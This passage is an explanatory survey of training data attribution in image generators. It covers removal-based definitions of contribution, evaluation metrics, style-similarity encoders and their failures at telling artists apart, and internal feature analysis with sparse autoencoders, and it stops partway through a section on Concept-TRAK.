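# Using a generative model's internals to trace its outputs to sources and styles

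## What does it mean to say that a source shaped an output?

Generative models are computer programs that produce images, music or text from patterns in large collections of existing work. Training data attribution estimates how much each source in that collection contributed to a particular output. A source can be a single photograph, everything by one painter, a record label's catalogue or a whole dataset. Artists and publishers hope to use these estimates to claim credit or payment, and engineers use them to find the data behind a model's mistakes.

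The way a generator is trained makes its outputs hard to trace to their sources. The generator does not paste its outputs together from stored files; if it did, tracing them would be easy.

### Training and generation

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take an image from the training set, mix random noise into it and have a neural network predict the noise. The error on that image is the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction, averaged over many noise levels:

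error(x) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here x is the image, ε the noise, x_t the image with noise at level t, and ε_θ the network's prediction. The θ stands for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers (often billions) that determine what it computes. For each training image, one can calculate a gradient, the direction and amount by which each parameter would have to change to lower the error on that image. Training consists of a very large number of small steps along these gradients. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Journey, Not the Destination* that a single training example affects training only through its gradient. A painting therefore affects the model through a series of small changes to parameters that every other image in the training set also changes.

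Generation runs the process in reverse. The program starts from pure random noise, and at each step the network estimates the noise and the program removes a little of it. The models that Georgiev and colleagues studied repeat this a thousand times. A text-to-image model also receives the user's prompt at each step. Different features of the picture are settled at different steps. For one generated horse, counting down from step 1,000, the chance that the finished picture would contain a horse rose sharply between steps 650 and 500, while details such as the animal's colour could still change afterwards. Different training images can influence whether there is a horse and what colour it is, so asking what shaped the picture as a whole may be too coarse.

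A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error is large when the actual next token had a low probability. Gradient steps then adjust the network's parameters to reduce this error. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. Deployed systems often also fetch documents and add them to the prompt, where they can shape the answer without having affected the parameters.

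Activations are the numbers a network computes while turning an input into an output. Unlike parameters, they change with each input. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, sound or text, and similar items have embeddings that are close together. Image embeddings often come from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

### Resemblance, contribution and use

Someone who says that a generated picture "comes from" an artist's work may be making any of three claims, which Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*. They write about text, but the distinctions apply easily to images and music.

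Saying that a work shaped an output can mean that the output resembles it. A viewer can judge this by eye, or a program can measure the distance between the two embeddings, without access to the model. Wührl and colleagues stress that such similarity does not show that the model relied on the work, which may never have been in the training set.

Another meaning is that the work causally contributed, so the output would have been different without it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the names "corroborative" for attribution by resemblance and "contributive" for attribution by cause. A contributing text can look unconnected to the output, and a training image can resemble the output even though it pushed the model away from it. Georgiev and colleagues found that the "negative influencers" at later stages of generation looked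 more like the finished picture. Their explanation is that once a picture is set to show a horse, the training images that can still divert the process are mostly of other horses, say of a different colour.

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, give the clearest illustration that resemblance alone doesn't show whether a source shaped an output. They took a picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks and found its nearest neighbour in the training set, an eighteenth-century view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones. They then removed every work by Jones. This didn't require retraining, because the model's components are trained on different portions of the data and they could drop the ones exposed to Jones. Starting from the same noise, the reduced model produced almost the same picture. They repeated the test with a model trained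 on only 1,336 artworks. There the nearest neighbour was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works changed the picture markedly.

The remaining claim is that someone used the work in building or running the model. Wührl and colleagues include any use, even in an intermediate model whose output then served as training data. They judge this the easiest and cheapest criterion to meet if everyone cooperates, because open records would show whether the work was used. Without cooperation, an outsider can prompt a model with the start of a proprietary text and see whether it supplies the rest. If it does, that suggests the text was in the training data, though the model may have learned the passage from quotations elsewhere. If it doesn't, the text may still have been used, since models do not reproduce most of what they were trained on.

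If a source contributed to an output through training, it must have been used in training, but a source can be used in training without contributing noticeably to a given output. Resemblance between a source and an output establishes neither use nor contribution. A search tool that displays the nearest images in a known training set therefore shows that those images resemble the output and were used in training, but not whether they contributed to it. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "model attribution" for the separate task of identifying which model made an image.

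### Contribution as the effect of removal

Contribution is the hardest of the three to establish, and researchers usually define it by imagining the source removed. In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) ask how the generated images would differ if an artist's portfolio had never been in the data. They note that rebuilding the model without the portfolio answers this exactly, and that attribution methods only approximate the answer.

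Dai and Gifford spell out the comparison. Let D be the full training set and s the source. Train one model on D and another on D without s, give both the same prompt and the same random noise, and measure how far apart the two outputs are:

contribution of s = distance( output of the model trained on D, output of the model trained on D without s )

The shared noise is essential because a single model turns different starting noise into different pictures. Georgiev and colleagues observed that two diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to generate similar images from the same random seed, the setting that fixes the noise. But the match isn't exact, so some of the difference between the two pictures will always come from randomness in training.

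There is a second way to measure the effect, which leaves the original picture alone and compares how probable each model makes it. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, use this version, with x the generated picture, c the prompt and k the removed group:

score of k = ELBO(x | c; full model) − ELBO(x | c; model without k)

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a computable lower bound on the log probability that a model assigns to a picture. A positive score means that the model accounts for the picture better with group k in its training data. This score can disagree with a measure of how much the output changes when the group is removed. Without a certain painter's work in its training data, a model might turn the same noise into a different scene, yet still assign the original scene a reasonably high probability. Anyone who quotes an attribution figure should know which of the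 two it measures.

The definition also leaves open what to remove. Dai and Gifford call it a "unit", which in their experiments is a single image, all images of one person or all works by one artist. A single work is easy to delimit because it is a file, although there may be duplicates and crops. An artist's works can in principle be listed. A style is harder to delimit. A river landscape by Alfred Sisley belongs to Sisley's work, to Impressionism and to landscape painting, so what removing "the style" means depends on which of these groups is meant. Wang and colleagues used two kinds of style group in their experiments, each based on a different idea of what a style is. One kind was collections of pictures that users of the portfolio site Behance had agreed looked alike, and the other was the works of well-known painters. *GUDA* does not allow groups to overlap, so each picture counts towards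 only one style, and Murata and colleagues leave overlapping groups to future work. Copyright law protects works but not styles as such.

Adding up the effects of individual works doesn't give the effect of the group either. A model often learns the same thing from several works in a group, so it can do without any one of them but not without the whole group. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a small example with four groups of training data, where an output appears whenever the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Groups 1 and 2 might be the works of two painters with the same style, and groups 3 and 4 two collections of harbour photographs. Removing any single group changes nothing, so each of the four has a contribution of zero, even though the output disappears when groups 1 and 2 are removed together.

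### How researchers test an attribution method

An attribution method takes a model and an output and returns a score for each training example or source. Evaluating these scores requires something to compare them with. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, dismiss the obvious check of looking at the top-ranked images as subjective and unreliable, because visual similarity does not fully capture influence. The alternatives involve training more models.

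**Leave-one-out removal** applies the definition by retraining the model without each source in turn, regenerating the output, and checking whether the sources with high scores are the ones whose removal changes it. For N sources, this takes N + 1 trainings. Dai and Gifford did this for every image in two sets of handwritten digits, one of 256 images and one of 1,024, which required training 1,282 models. This is the most direct test of whether a particular source mattered. But if removing a source changes nothing, the source may have been irrelevant, or another source may have made up for its absence, as the four groups show.

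Small effects are also hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured how much a model's output varies when the model is retrained on the same data with a different random seed. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this variance was typically 3.43 times the variance from changing the training subset. Removing a single picture changes the training data far less than swapping one random subset for another, so detecting the effect of one picture would take a great many repeat trainings.

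**Group removal** makes the effect large enough to see. Georgiev and colleagues removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images that scored highest for a given output, retrained the model and generated again from the same seed. In a related test, they used the retrained model for only a short stretch of the generation process. In that test, removing the images chosen by TRAK, a gradient-based method, changed the range of resulting pictures more than removing the same number of images chosen for their similarity to the output, at all three sizes. This is good evidence that the TRAK list as a whole mattered more than the list of similar images, but it doesn't show whether any particular image belonged on the list.

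When the groups are styles or artists, the corresponding test retrains the model once for each group, leaving that group out. Even this takes a lot of compute, so for large models Murata and colleagues, in *GUDA*, start each retraining from the same pretrained model and leave the group out of the later training only. The pretrained model may already have learned something of that style, so their reference answer for large models is the effect of removing the style from the last stage of training rather than from all of it.

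**The linear datamodeling score**, introduced by Park and colleagues, has become the standard measure. It uses random, equal-sized subsets of the training set instead of removing chosen sources. Researchers train a model on each subset and measure some quantity for the output of interest, such as the probability the model gives it. The attribution method's prediction for each subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, which shows how well the two orderings agree.

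Suppose a training set has four paintings, A, B, C and D, and a method gives them scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1 for some generated picture. Three models, each trained on two of the paintings, then produce these (invented) results:

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured value | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| A, D | 7 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| B, C | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 2 |

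The differences between predicted and measured ranks are 0, 1 and 1. Spearman's formula for n subsets is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5 here. Perfect agreement would give 1, and exactly reversed orders would give −1. Three subsets are too few to rely on, because without ties they allow only four possible values. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500 models, and average the result over many outputs.

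The score is appealing because it measures how well a method predicts the behavior of retrained models, regardless of how the top-ranked images look, and because the same retrained models can be used to compare any number of methods. In practice, scores are modest. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested versions of TRAK on a small diffusion model. On generated images, the version that seemed theoretically correct scored about 0.15, while a variant with no theoretical justification scored 0.24. They could not explain why the variant did better.

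Part of the shortfall from 1 comes from how the correlation is measured. Vary and colleagues show that random variation in training divides the measured correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of training noise to real effect and R is the number of retrainings per subset. With their λ of 3.43 and the usual five retrainings, a true correlation of 0.39 would be measured as 0.30. Their correction for this reproduced the usual five-retraining score with two to five times fewer trainings, but they tested it on classifiers and a small language model, not on image generators.

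Other limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. The score depends only on order, so doubling every painting's score, or stretching the gaps between them, can leave it unchanged. A high value therefore doesn't justify reading a painting's score of 0.4 as a 40 per cent share. And because the predictions are sums, they miss joint effects. In the example of the four groups, a method that treats the groups alike, as their symmetry demands, must predict the same result for a model trained on groups 1 and 2 as for one trained on 1 and 3, even though only the second model can produce the output. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) raises the related objection that, for traits that appear in more than half of the training images, removing examples at random has little effect until enough of them are gone, and then has a sharp effect.

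Removing random subsets also differs greatly from the removal that an artist cares about. Georgiev and colleagues used random halves of the training set, and a random half usually contains about half of each artist's work. A method can predict the effect of such broad changes well and still be useless for deciding whether one painter mattered. Dai and Gifford emphasize this point and note that most current methods have never been given a leave-one-out test.

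Retraining also takes a lot of compute. According to *Concept-TRAK*, training one barely adequate text-to-image model on MS COCO, a mid-sized set of captioned photographs, takes about eight days on one graphics processor. It gives 64 models as a common minimum, so a single evaluation would take over 500 processor-days. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that leave-one-out tests and the datamodeling score typically need hundreds or even thousands of retrainings. Retraining a commercial image generator even 64 times is not realistic.

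The exemplar benchmark of Wang and colleagues needs less computation because it adds a source instead of removing one. They started with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, and trained it for six more minutes on a known "exemplar", which was either one photograph of an object or a small set of pictures in one style, about seven on average. They then had the altered model generate pictures of that object or in that style. The exemplar must have influenced these pictures, since the model had just been trained on it. Repeating this gave them more than 18,000 models and four million images.

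To test retrieval, Wang and colleagues mixed the exemplars with a million random images from LAION, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion, and checked how often a method placed the right exemplar among its top ten. Guessing would succeed about once in 100,000 tries. Standard embeddings succeeded 19 to 55 per cent of the time for objects, but only 17 to 23 per cent for styles, and an embedding designed to describe style did worse than general-purpose ones such as CLIP. The task is hard partly because the right answer can be unclear. For "a charcoal painting of a bird", both charcoal drawings and photographs of birds are reasonable matches.

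A method that fails this benchmark has missed a strong and recent influence, but passing it is less informative. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the ground truth is only partial, because the vast number of images used in pretraining also influenced the result. They also checked whether success carried over to models fine-tuned on larger sets of unrelated photographs. It carried over fairly well for sets of 10 and 100 but less well for sets of 1,000, which are still tiny beside the hundreds of millions of images in LAION. Wang and colleagues also discarded object categories in which the fine-tuned model failed to reproduce the exemplar faithfully, so in the remaining object tests, influence nearly always shows up as likeness. A method that measured only resemblance could do well on those tests, even though it would still have credited Thomas Jones with the view of Castel Gandolfo.

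## Can similarity in a feature space identify an artist or a style?

The most common way to look for a picture's sources is to search for its nearest neighbours. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns pictures into embeddings, processes the generated picture and then every candidate source. A program compares the picture's embedding a with each candidate's embedding b by their cosine similarity, and lists the candidates from highest to lowest:

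cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The method also works for sound. Barnett et al. (2024) compared generated audio with more than five million song clips and validated the matches in a listening study.

A CLIP embedding can have 768 numbers, none of them labelled, but three labelled numbers are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose they measure how strongly a picture shows a dog, how strongly it shows a harbour and how loose its brushwork is. The generated picture shows a dog in loose brushwork, and one of the two candidates is by a painter who also uses loose brushwork but paints harbours.

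| Picture | Dog, harbour, brushwork | Cosine with the generated picture | Cosine with dog and harbour divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated painting of a dog | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph of a dog | (2, 0, 0) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Harbour by the painter | (0, 2, 1) | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With the original numbers, the photograph ranks first by a wide margin because it shares the subject. Shrinking the subject numbers moves the painter to first place. Style descriptors are encoders designed to do this, although no one can simply pick out the subject numbers in a real embedding.

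### Teaching an encoder to ignore the subject

In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), the best-known style descriptor. They defined style as the overall characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as colour, brushwork and composition. For training data, they took 12 million captioned LAION images with high aesthetic ratings and searched the captions for the names of artists, media and movements. After dropping overly common tags and merging duplicates, they had 511,921 images with 3,840 tags, a collection they named LAION-Styles.

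They started from CLIP and trained it further with two objectives. One pulls together the embeddings of images that share a tag. If s_ij is the cosine similarity of two such images, i and j, the error is in essence

error(i, j) = −log( exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ) )

where k runs over the images in the same small training batch and τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the error punishes close rivals. The error falls as i becomes more similar to j than to the other images. Because a painting of a dog and one of a harbour may share an artist's tag, the encoder has to rely on something other than the subject.

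The other objective trains the encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. Encoders for recognising objects usually learn from copies with changed colours or added blur, which teaches them to ignore the properties that make up a style. Somepalli and colleagues used only flipped, rotated and resized copies.

On WikiArt, a collection of 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists, a painting's nearest neighbour was by the same artist 64.6 per cent of the time with CSD, against 59.4 per cent with CLIP and 0.09 per cent by chance. CSD's special training therefore added about five points to the result from CLIP, a general-purpose encoder. Matching style is also hard for people. In a survey, 30 untrained people tried to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given work, and they did worse than nearly all the encoders.

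Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos (2024), in *IntroStyle*, obtained a much larger improvement without training anything. They used the activations of Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the style descriptor. Their method adds a little noise to a picture, passes it through the generator's denoising network with an empty prompt and reads the activations at one block of layers. These activations form a stack of grids, called channels, each of which records how strongly the network responds to some pattern at every position in the picture. For each channel c, IntroStyle keeps only the mean μ_c and the standard deviation σ_c over all positions. That throws away where things are, and with it much of the information about what the picture shows. The distance between pictures 1 and 2 is then

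distance² = Σ_c (μ_c1 − μ_c2)² + Σ_c (σ_c1 − σ_c2)²

Kumar and colleagues also built a test set called ArtSplit to separate style from subject. They used ChatGPT to write separate descriptions of style and subject for two famous paintings by each of 50 artists, and Stable Diffusion to generate 12 pictures for every combination of style and subject. A search that starts from Van Gogh's *Starry Night* should return other subjects in Van Gogh's style, not starry nights in other styles. The table gives their results for both collections.

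| Encoder | WikiArt: right artist first | WikiArt: right artist in top 10 | WikiArt: right artist in top 100 | ArtSplit: style match (higher is better) | ArtSplit: subject match (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.5% | 83.0% | 95.2% | 0.642 | 0.223 |
| CSD | 64.6% | 85.7% | 95.6% | 0.636 | 0.183 |
| IntroStyle | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.1% | 0.823 | 0.114 |

IntroStyle is far better at ranking the right artist first, but its advantage disappears when the top hundred candidates are considered. The ArtSplit result may also overstate its accuracy, because the same model generated the test pictures and supplied the activations. Although IntroStyle uses a generator's activations, it doesn't detect what the generator was trained on, because the network produces activations for any picture, including one painted after its training ended.

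Searches that start from generated pictures are much less successful. Somepalli and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate ten pictures "in the style of" each of 400 artists, then searched LAION-Styles for the image nearest to each picture. With the CSD encoder, the nearest image was labelled with the requested artist's name 24.5 per cent of the time, and 4.9 per cent of the time when the prompt also asked for a dog. A mismatch may mean that the encoder missed a good imitation or that the generator did not produce one.

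### The artist or the school

When CSD picked the wrong artist on WikiArt, it usually still picked the right movement. Somepalli and colleagues found that it regularly confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, and Picasso with Georges Braque. *ArtSeek* (2025) reports a similar gap with a different encoder. Its classifier identified a painting's genre correctly 80.6 per cent of the time, but identified the correct artist from 2,501 candidates only 29.6 per cent of the time.

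Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, devised a check for whether a score can single out an artist at all. It compares the artist's works with each other and with those of the most similar rival:

gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − median similarity to the closest other artist's works

For the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan, CSD gives a median similarity of 0.289 among his own works and 0.319 between his works and Ivan Shishkin's, a gap of −0.030. A typical Levitan is therefore closer to a Shishkin than to another Levitan. The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists in a collection that Frochte had checked image by image. The evidence is weak for most of the 20 because there were only 10 to 27 works per artist, but the overall rate remained similar when Frochte resampled the works. In a larger collection, the share of artists with a negative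 gap rose from about 11 per cent with 89 artists to 39 per cent with 1,639, because each added artist is another possible closer match.

The gap also predicted CSD's results on generated pictures. Frochte used four current image generators to imitate four artists with clearly positive gaps and four with negative ones. CSD ranked the intended artist first for 88 of 95 pictures in the positive group and for 1 of 92 in the negative group. It ranked Shishkin first for most of the imitations of Levitan. CSD also ranked the correct artist first for only 2 of 24 real works in the negative group, so its result on the generated pictures doesn't mean that the generators failed to imitate these artists.

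A positive gap can also mislead. Goya had one of the largest gaps, and CSD ranked him first for every picture generated with his name in the prompt. Frochte then removed his name, leaving only the technique and a description of the scene, and Goya still ranked first for all 18 pictures. This happened because all the Goyas in the collection were etchings and CSD was matching the technique.

Part of the problem can be corrected. Some artists' works lie so close together in the embedding space that they match too many surrounding pictures, and a formula that lowers similarity scores in crowded regions reduces this. With scores averaged over each artist's works, the formula cut the number of negative gaps from 12 to 4. But it raised the result for the generated pictures in the negative group only from 1 to 3 of 92. The three other encoders that Frochte tried, including CLIP, also confused artists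 of the same tradition. Frochte suspects that CSD's training adds to the confusion, since it counts two Impressionists who share the tag "impressionism" as a match. Frochte did not test IntroStyle, so it is unknown whether its better retrieval would help with these artists.

Similarity can also reflect the painter when the aim is to identify a style. *Style or Signature?* (2026) classified paintings by movement according to their nearest neighbours, and found that an encoder can arrive at the right movement by recognising the painter. Excluding the painter's other works from the neighbours addresses this problem. Doing so exposed the problem for Joan Miró, whose earlier score had probably depended on the encoder recognising him rather than on anything he shared with other Surrealists. A style score that has not passed such a test may therefore measure recognition of the painter instead.

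### Which artists a generator can imitate

A style score averaged over many pictures can also show how well a model imitates an artist. For each of 96 artists, Somepalli and colleagues averaged the CSD embeddings of the artist's works, generated pictures "in the style of" that artist with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and measured the similarity. Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov scored high. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name was popular in prompts, scored low, although the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 had imitated him well. The researchers later found a news report that the developers had excluded his work from the newer model's training data, and they guessed that the same had happened to several other low-scoring artists.

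The newer model also had a different text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, so it may instead have failed to connect some names with pictures that were still in the training data. A low score shows that putting an artist's name in the prompt doesn't produce the style, but it doesn't show why it fails to.

Somepalli and colleagues suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 means it is present. They chose these cut-offs by looking through the generated pictures, and Frochte's results make them unsafe as a general rule. More usefully, they found that when a prompt named two artists, the one the model imitated better usually dominated the picture. The model also tended to reproduce a painter's style better for painters of varied subjects when the prompt asked for something they rarely painted, such as a dog. The paper contradicts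 itself about prompts, associating style copying with short ones in one place and complex ones in another.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated the imitation threshold, which is the number of an artist's works a model must be trained on before it can imitate them. Measuring it directly would require training a series of models on increasing numbers of an artist's images, which they estimated could cost $10 million for a single artist, so they compared different artists within an existing model instead. For 400 classical and 400 modern artists, they estimated how many images of each artist's work were in the training data, generated 1,000 pictures per artist and scored the imitations with CSD. They then sorted the artists by image count and used a standard statistical procedure to find the point at which the scores jump.

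For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the jump came at 112 images for classical artists and 198 for modern ones. For version 2.1, it came at 185 and 241. The thresholds for famous people's faces ranged from 234 to 527. The revised paper, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025), gives a range of 200 to 700 images across artists and faces.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The method treats artists as interchangeable, so an artist with 150 images is taken to show how another would have scored with 150. It also assumes that the model learns equally from every image and that only the number of images explains why artists with more of them score higher. Some counts were badly off. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa, for example, had 19 images under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa". The style threshold also inherits CSD's weaknesses, since the score may jump once a model has learned the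 style of an artist's school. As a check, an art expert rated pictures for 20 styles and agreed with the threshold for 95 per cent of them. This is encouraging, but it is one person's judgement on a small sample.

Even an accurate threshold would not protect an artist with few works online, because it applies only to a model's original training. Anyone can train an open model further on a few pictures, as Wang and colleagues did with their exemplars.

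### From resemblance to contribution

One method tries to get from resemblance to contribution without using the generator. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, start from the fact that the ideal noise prediction for a fixed training set can be calculated directly. It is a weighted average over the training images, in which those closest to the noisy picture count most. A model that followed this formula exactly would only reproduce its training images, so Zhao and colleagues apply it to small patches, which a generator can recombine into new pictures. The weight of a training patch u for a patch x_t of the noisy picture is

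weight(u) = exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ u‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ)) / (the same expression summed over all training patches)

where ᾱ is the share of the original signal left at that noise level. To score a training image, the method takes its best-matching patches for each position in the generated picture, adds up their weights and averages over several noise levels. Zhao and colleagues report that the method comes close to gradient-based ones on the linear datamodeling score, the measure based on retraining with random subsets. The result suggests that resemblance can say something about contribution if one measures it the way a denoiser would. But the formula contains nothing about the particular generator, so two models trained on the same images would get the same attributions for the same picture, even if one of them had learned far more from a given painter.

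Frochte's experiments show that a style score can identify the wrong artist as a picture's source. Frochte trained small add-ons for the image generator FLUX.1-dev, each on the works of a single artist, and used them to make new pictures. Of 60 pictures from the add-on trained on Levitan, 51 scored closer to Shishkin's works than to Levitan's. All 57 from the add-on trained on the Victorian painter Frederic Leighton scored closer to the works of his contemporary John William Godward than to Leighton's.

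The opposite error also occurs. Thomas Jones's view of Castel Gandolfo was the nearest neighbour of a picture that hardly changed without his works. Nearest-neighbour search always returns a result. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), whose work went into a picture may often have no answer for models trained on large datasets, and how often a search names someone anyway must be measured separately.

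Similarity search is still useful. It is often the only method available to artists who have no access to the model, and it can help show whether a generator is producing pictures that could pass for theirs. Many artists care about this more than about causation, and such pictures can take away commissions whatever the model learned them from. Resemblance also matters in copyright law, which includes a test for substantial similarity between works. For these purposes, the scores need to agree with what people perceive. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) cites a study of music in which rankings by audio embedding mostly matched listeners' judgements.

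A search can also make better tests practical. Removing each of a thousand artists in turn is impractical for a large model, but removing the ten most similar may not be. On WikiArt, all three encoders in the table ranked a work by the right artist in the top hundred for about 95 per cent of paintings. The search will miss sources that contributed without resembling the output, and a person still has to judge the matches it finds. A cosine of 0.8 doesn't show why two images match. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the embedding with a list of named attributes, such as a garment's silhouette, material and pattern in its fashion example. A language model that can read images produces the list for each picture. The program ranks training images by how many attributes they share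 with the output, so an artist or a lawyer can see what a match is based on and dispute it.

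## Do the features inside a model show where a style came from?

An encoder such as CLIP processes only the finished picture, but researchers can also examine the generator's activations while it makes the picture. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate these activations into parts that people can name, some of which might correspond to styles. If a watercolour feature is active while a model generates a picture of a cat, researchers would like to know whose watercolours the model learned that feature from.

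### Breaking an activation into features

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning, and one number may rise in response to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than an activation has numbers. A list of 1,280 numbers allows at most 1,280 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these nearly perpendicular directions for different concepts as long as few are active at once.

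A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for such directions, called features. It approximates an activation a as

a ≈ b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_n f_n

Each f is a feature and stays the same for every picture. Each s is the strength of that feature in this particular activation, and b is a fixed offset. The autoencoder calculates the strengths with

s = ReLU(TopK(W(a − b) + c))

where W and c are learned numbers, TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Training adjusts W, b, c and the features to shrink the squared difference between a and its approximation. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature responds to, usually from the pictures in which it is strongest.

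Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, did this for SDXL Turbo, a fast variant of Stable Diffusion that can make a picture in one to four steps. They ran it on 1.5 million prompts and recorded what four of its blocks (groups of layers that take in the prompt) added to the activations at each of 256 positions in the picture. They then trained autoencoders with 5,120 features each on the resulting 384 million lists of numbers per block.

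To test a feature, they switched it on or off during generation:

new activation = a + αf

A positive α adds the feature and a negative α subtracts it. The researchers can also restrict the change to part of the picture. For example, adding one feature across a pirate's face gave the face a tiger's texture. This kind of test shows that a feature affects the picture, which a map of where the feature is active cannot show.

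Surkov and colleagues also generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, and moved the most relevant features from one picture to the other. They tried nine kinds of edit, including changes of style. For the same amount of change to the picture, moving features matched the edited prompt better than moving single neurons or whole activations in every kind of edit except deleting objects. Moving whole activations was still competitive.

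Most of the features that mattered for colour, material, background and style came from one block, which users of the model already called the "style" block. For a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue, the block's most active features controlled light and shadow, a blue or orange tint, and the look of animal hair. These are features of surface appearance, which is very different from the style of a particular painter.

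### A watercolour feature in FLUX.1

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one place in the network, but not what made them active. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced those connections in FLUX.1[schnell], a larger image generator. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, so that one can follow an earlier feature's effect through the layer. They then froze the rest of the calculation at the values it took for one prompt and one generation step. With everything else fixed, the input to any chosen feature is an exact sum:

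input to feature = constant + Σ (strength of earlier feature × weight of its connection) + prompt and noise + errors

The errors are whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The result is an attribution graph, a map of which earlier features raised or lowered the chosen one. Computing one graph takes about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

One of Mazur and colleagues' graphs, for a feature that responds to watercolour style, contained nothing about the object in the picture. Five features fed into the style, including one for clouds and steam, one for brightly multicoloured things such as flags and coloured pencils, and two that respond to words such as "light haze" and "pastel-colored" in the prompt. When the researchers turned all five down, a watercolour cat became more realistic. When they turned them up, the washes grew looser and the colours spilled, but the picture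 still showed a cat.

The watercolour experiment is the clearest case so far of a style being separated into parts inside a generator, but it is only an illustration. Mazur and colleagues had annotators label the results of ten other experiments without knowing which pictures had been altered. They left this one out because style has no yes-or-no criterion.

They also found that a style has to be set early in generation. The prompt side of the network supplied 89.9 per cent of the attribution at the first of four generation steps and 5.4 per cent at the last, averaged over 20 target features. Suppressing the watercolour features in the first two steps removed the style, but suppressing them in the last two did not visibly change the picture.

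### What an active feature leaves open

None of these experiments identifies a training picture. If switching off a style feature changes the output, the model used that feature to make the output. But the trained network contains no record of which works the model learned the feature from. Turner's watercolours, a million amateur ones or a mixture of the two could all have led to much the same feature.

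In the watercolour graph, a feature for clouds and steam feeds into the style, which suggests that the style's sources may not be watercolours. Photographs of steam, for example, may have helped the model learn it. The example pictures that researchers publish to explain a feature do not identify its sources either. For SDXL Turbo, the model itself generated these pictures.

Listing the training works in which the watercolour feature is strongest would be another similarity search, with the generator's activations as the embedding. It could go wrong in the same way as the search that found Thomas Jones's view of Castel Gandolfo.

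Several research groups have therefore adapted influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example. An influence function compares the gradient of the error on that example with the gradient of the quantity to be explained, usually the error on a particular output. To explain a concept, the researchers replace the error on the output with a measure of the concept.

### Attributing one concept within a picture

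*Concept-TRAK* does this for image generators, and it specifies the concept in words instead of using a sparse autoencoder. For a generated "pencil drawing of Pikachu", it starts from two noise predictions for the same noisy picture:

concept direction = ε_θ(x_t, "pencil drawing of Pikachu") − ε_θ(x_t, "pencil drawing")

The subtraction cancels much of what the two prompts share and leaves roughly what the word "Pikachu" adds, which is the concept direction. The method replaces the ordinary error with a loss whose gradient pushes the model in that direction. It also replaces the error on each training image with a measure of how that image would pull the generated picture towards itself. Training images whose pull aligns with the concept direction get high scores.

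To test this, the researchers trained a small model on blue triangles and on red and blue circles, then used it to generate red triangles. They trained another on photographs of faces that included no smiling men in glasses. For each generated picture, they checked what share of the ten highest-ranked training images contained the concept in question. They compared the method with TRAK, D-TRAK (the variant whose success Zheng and colleagues could not explain) and DAS, another gradient-based method.

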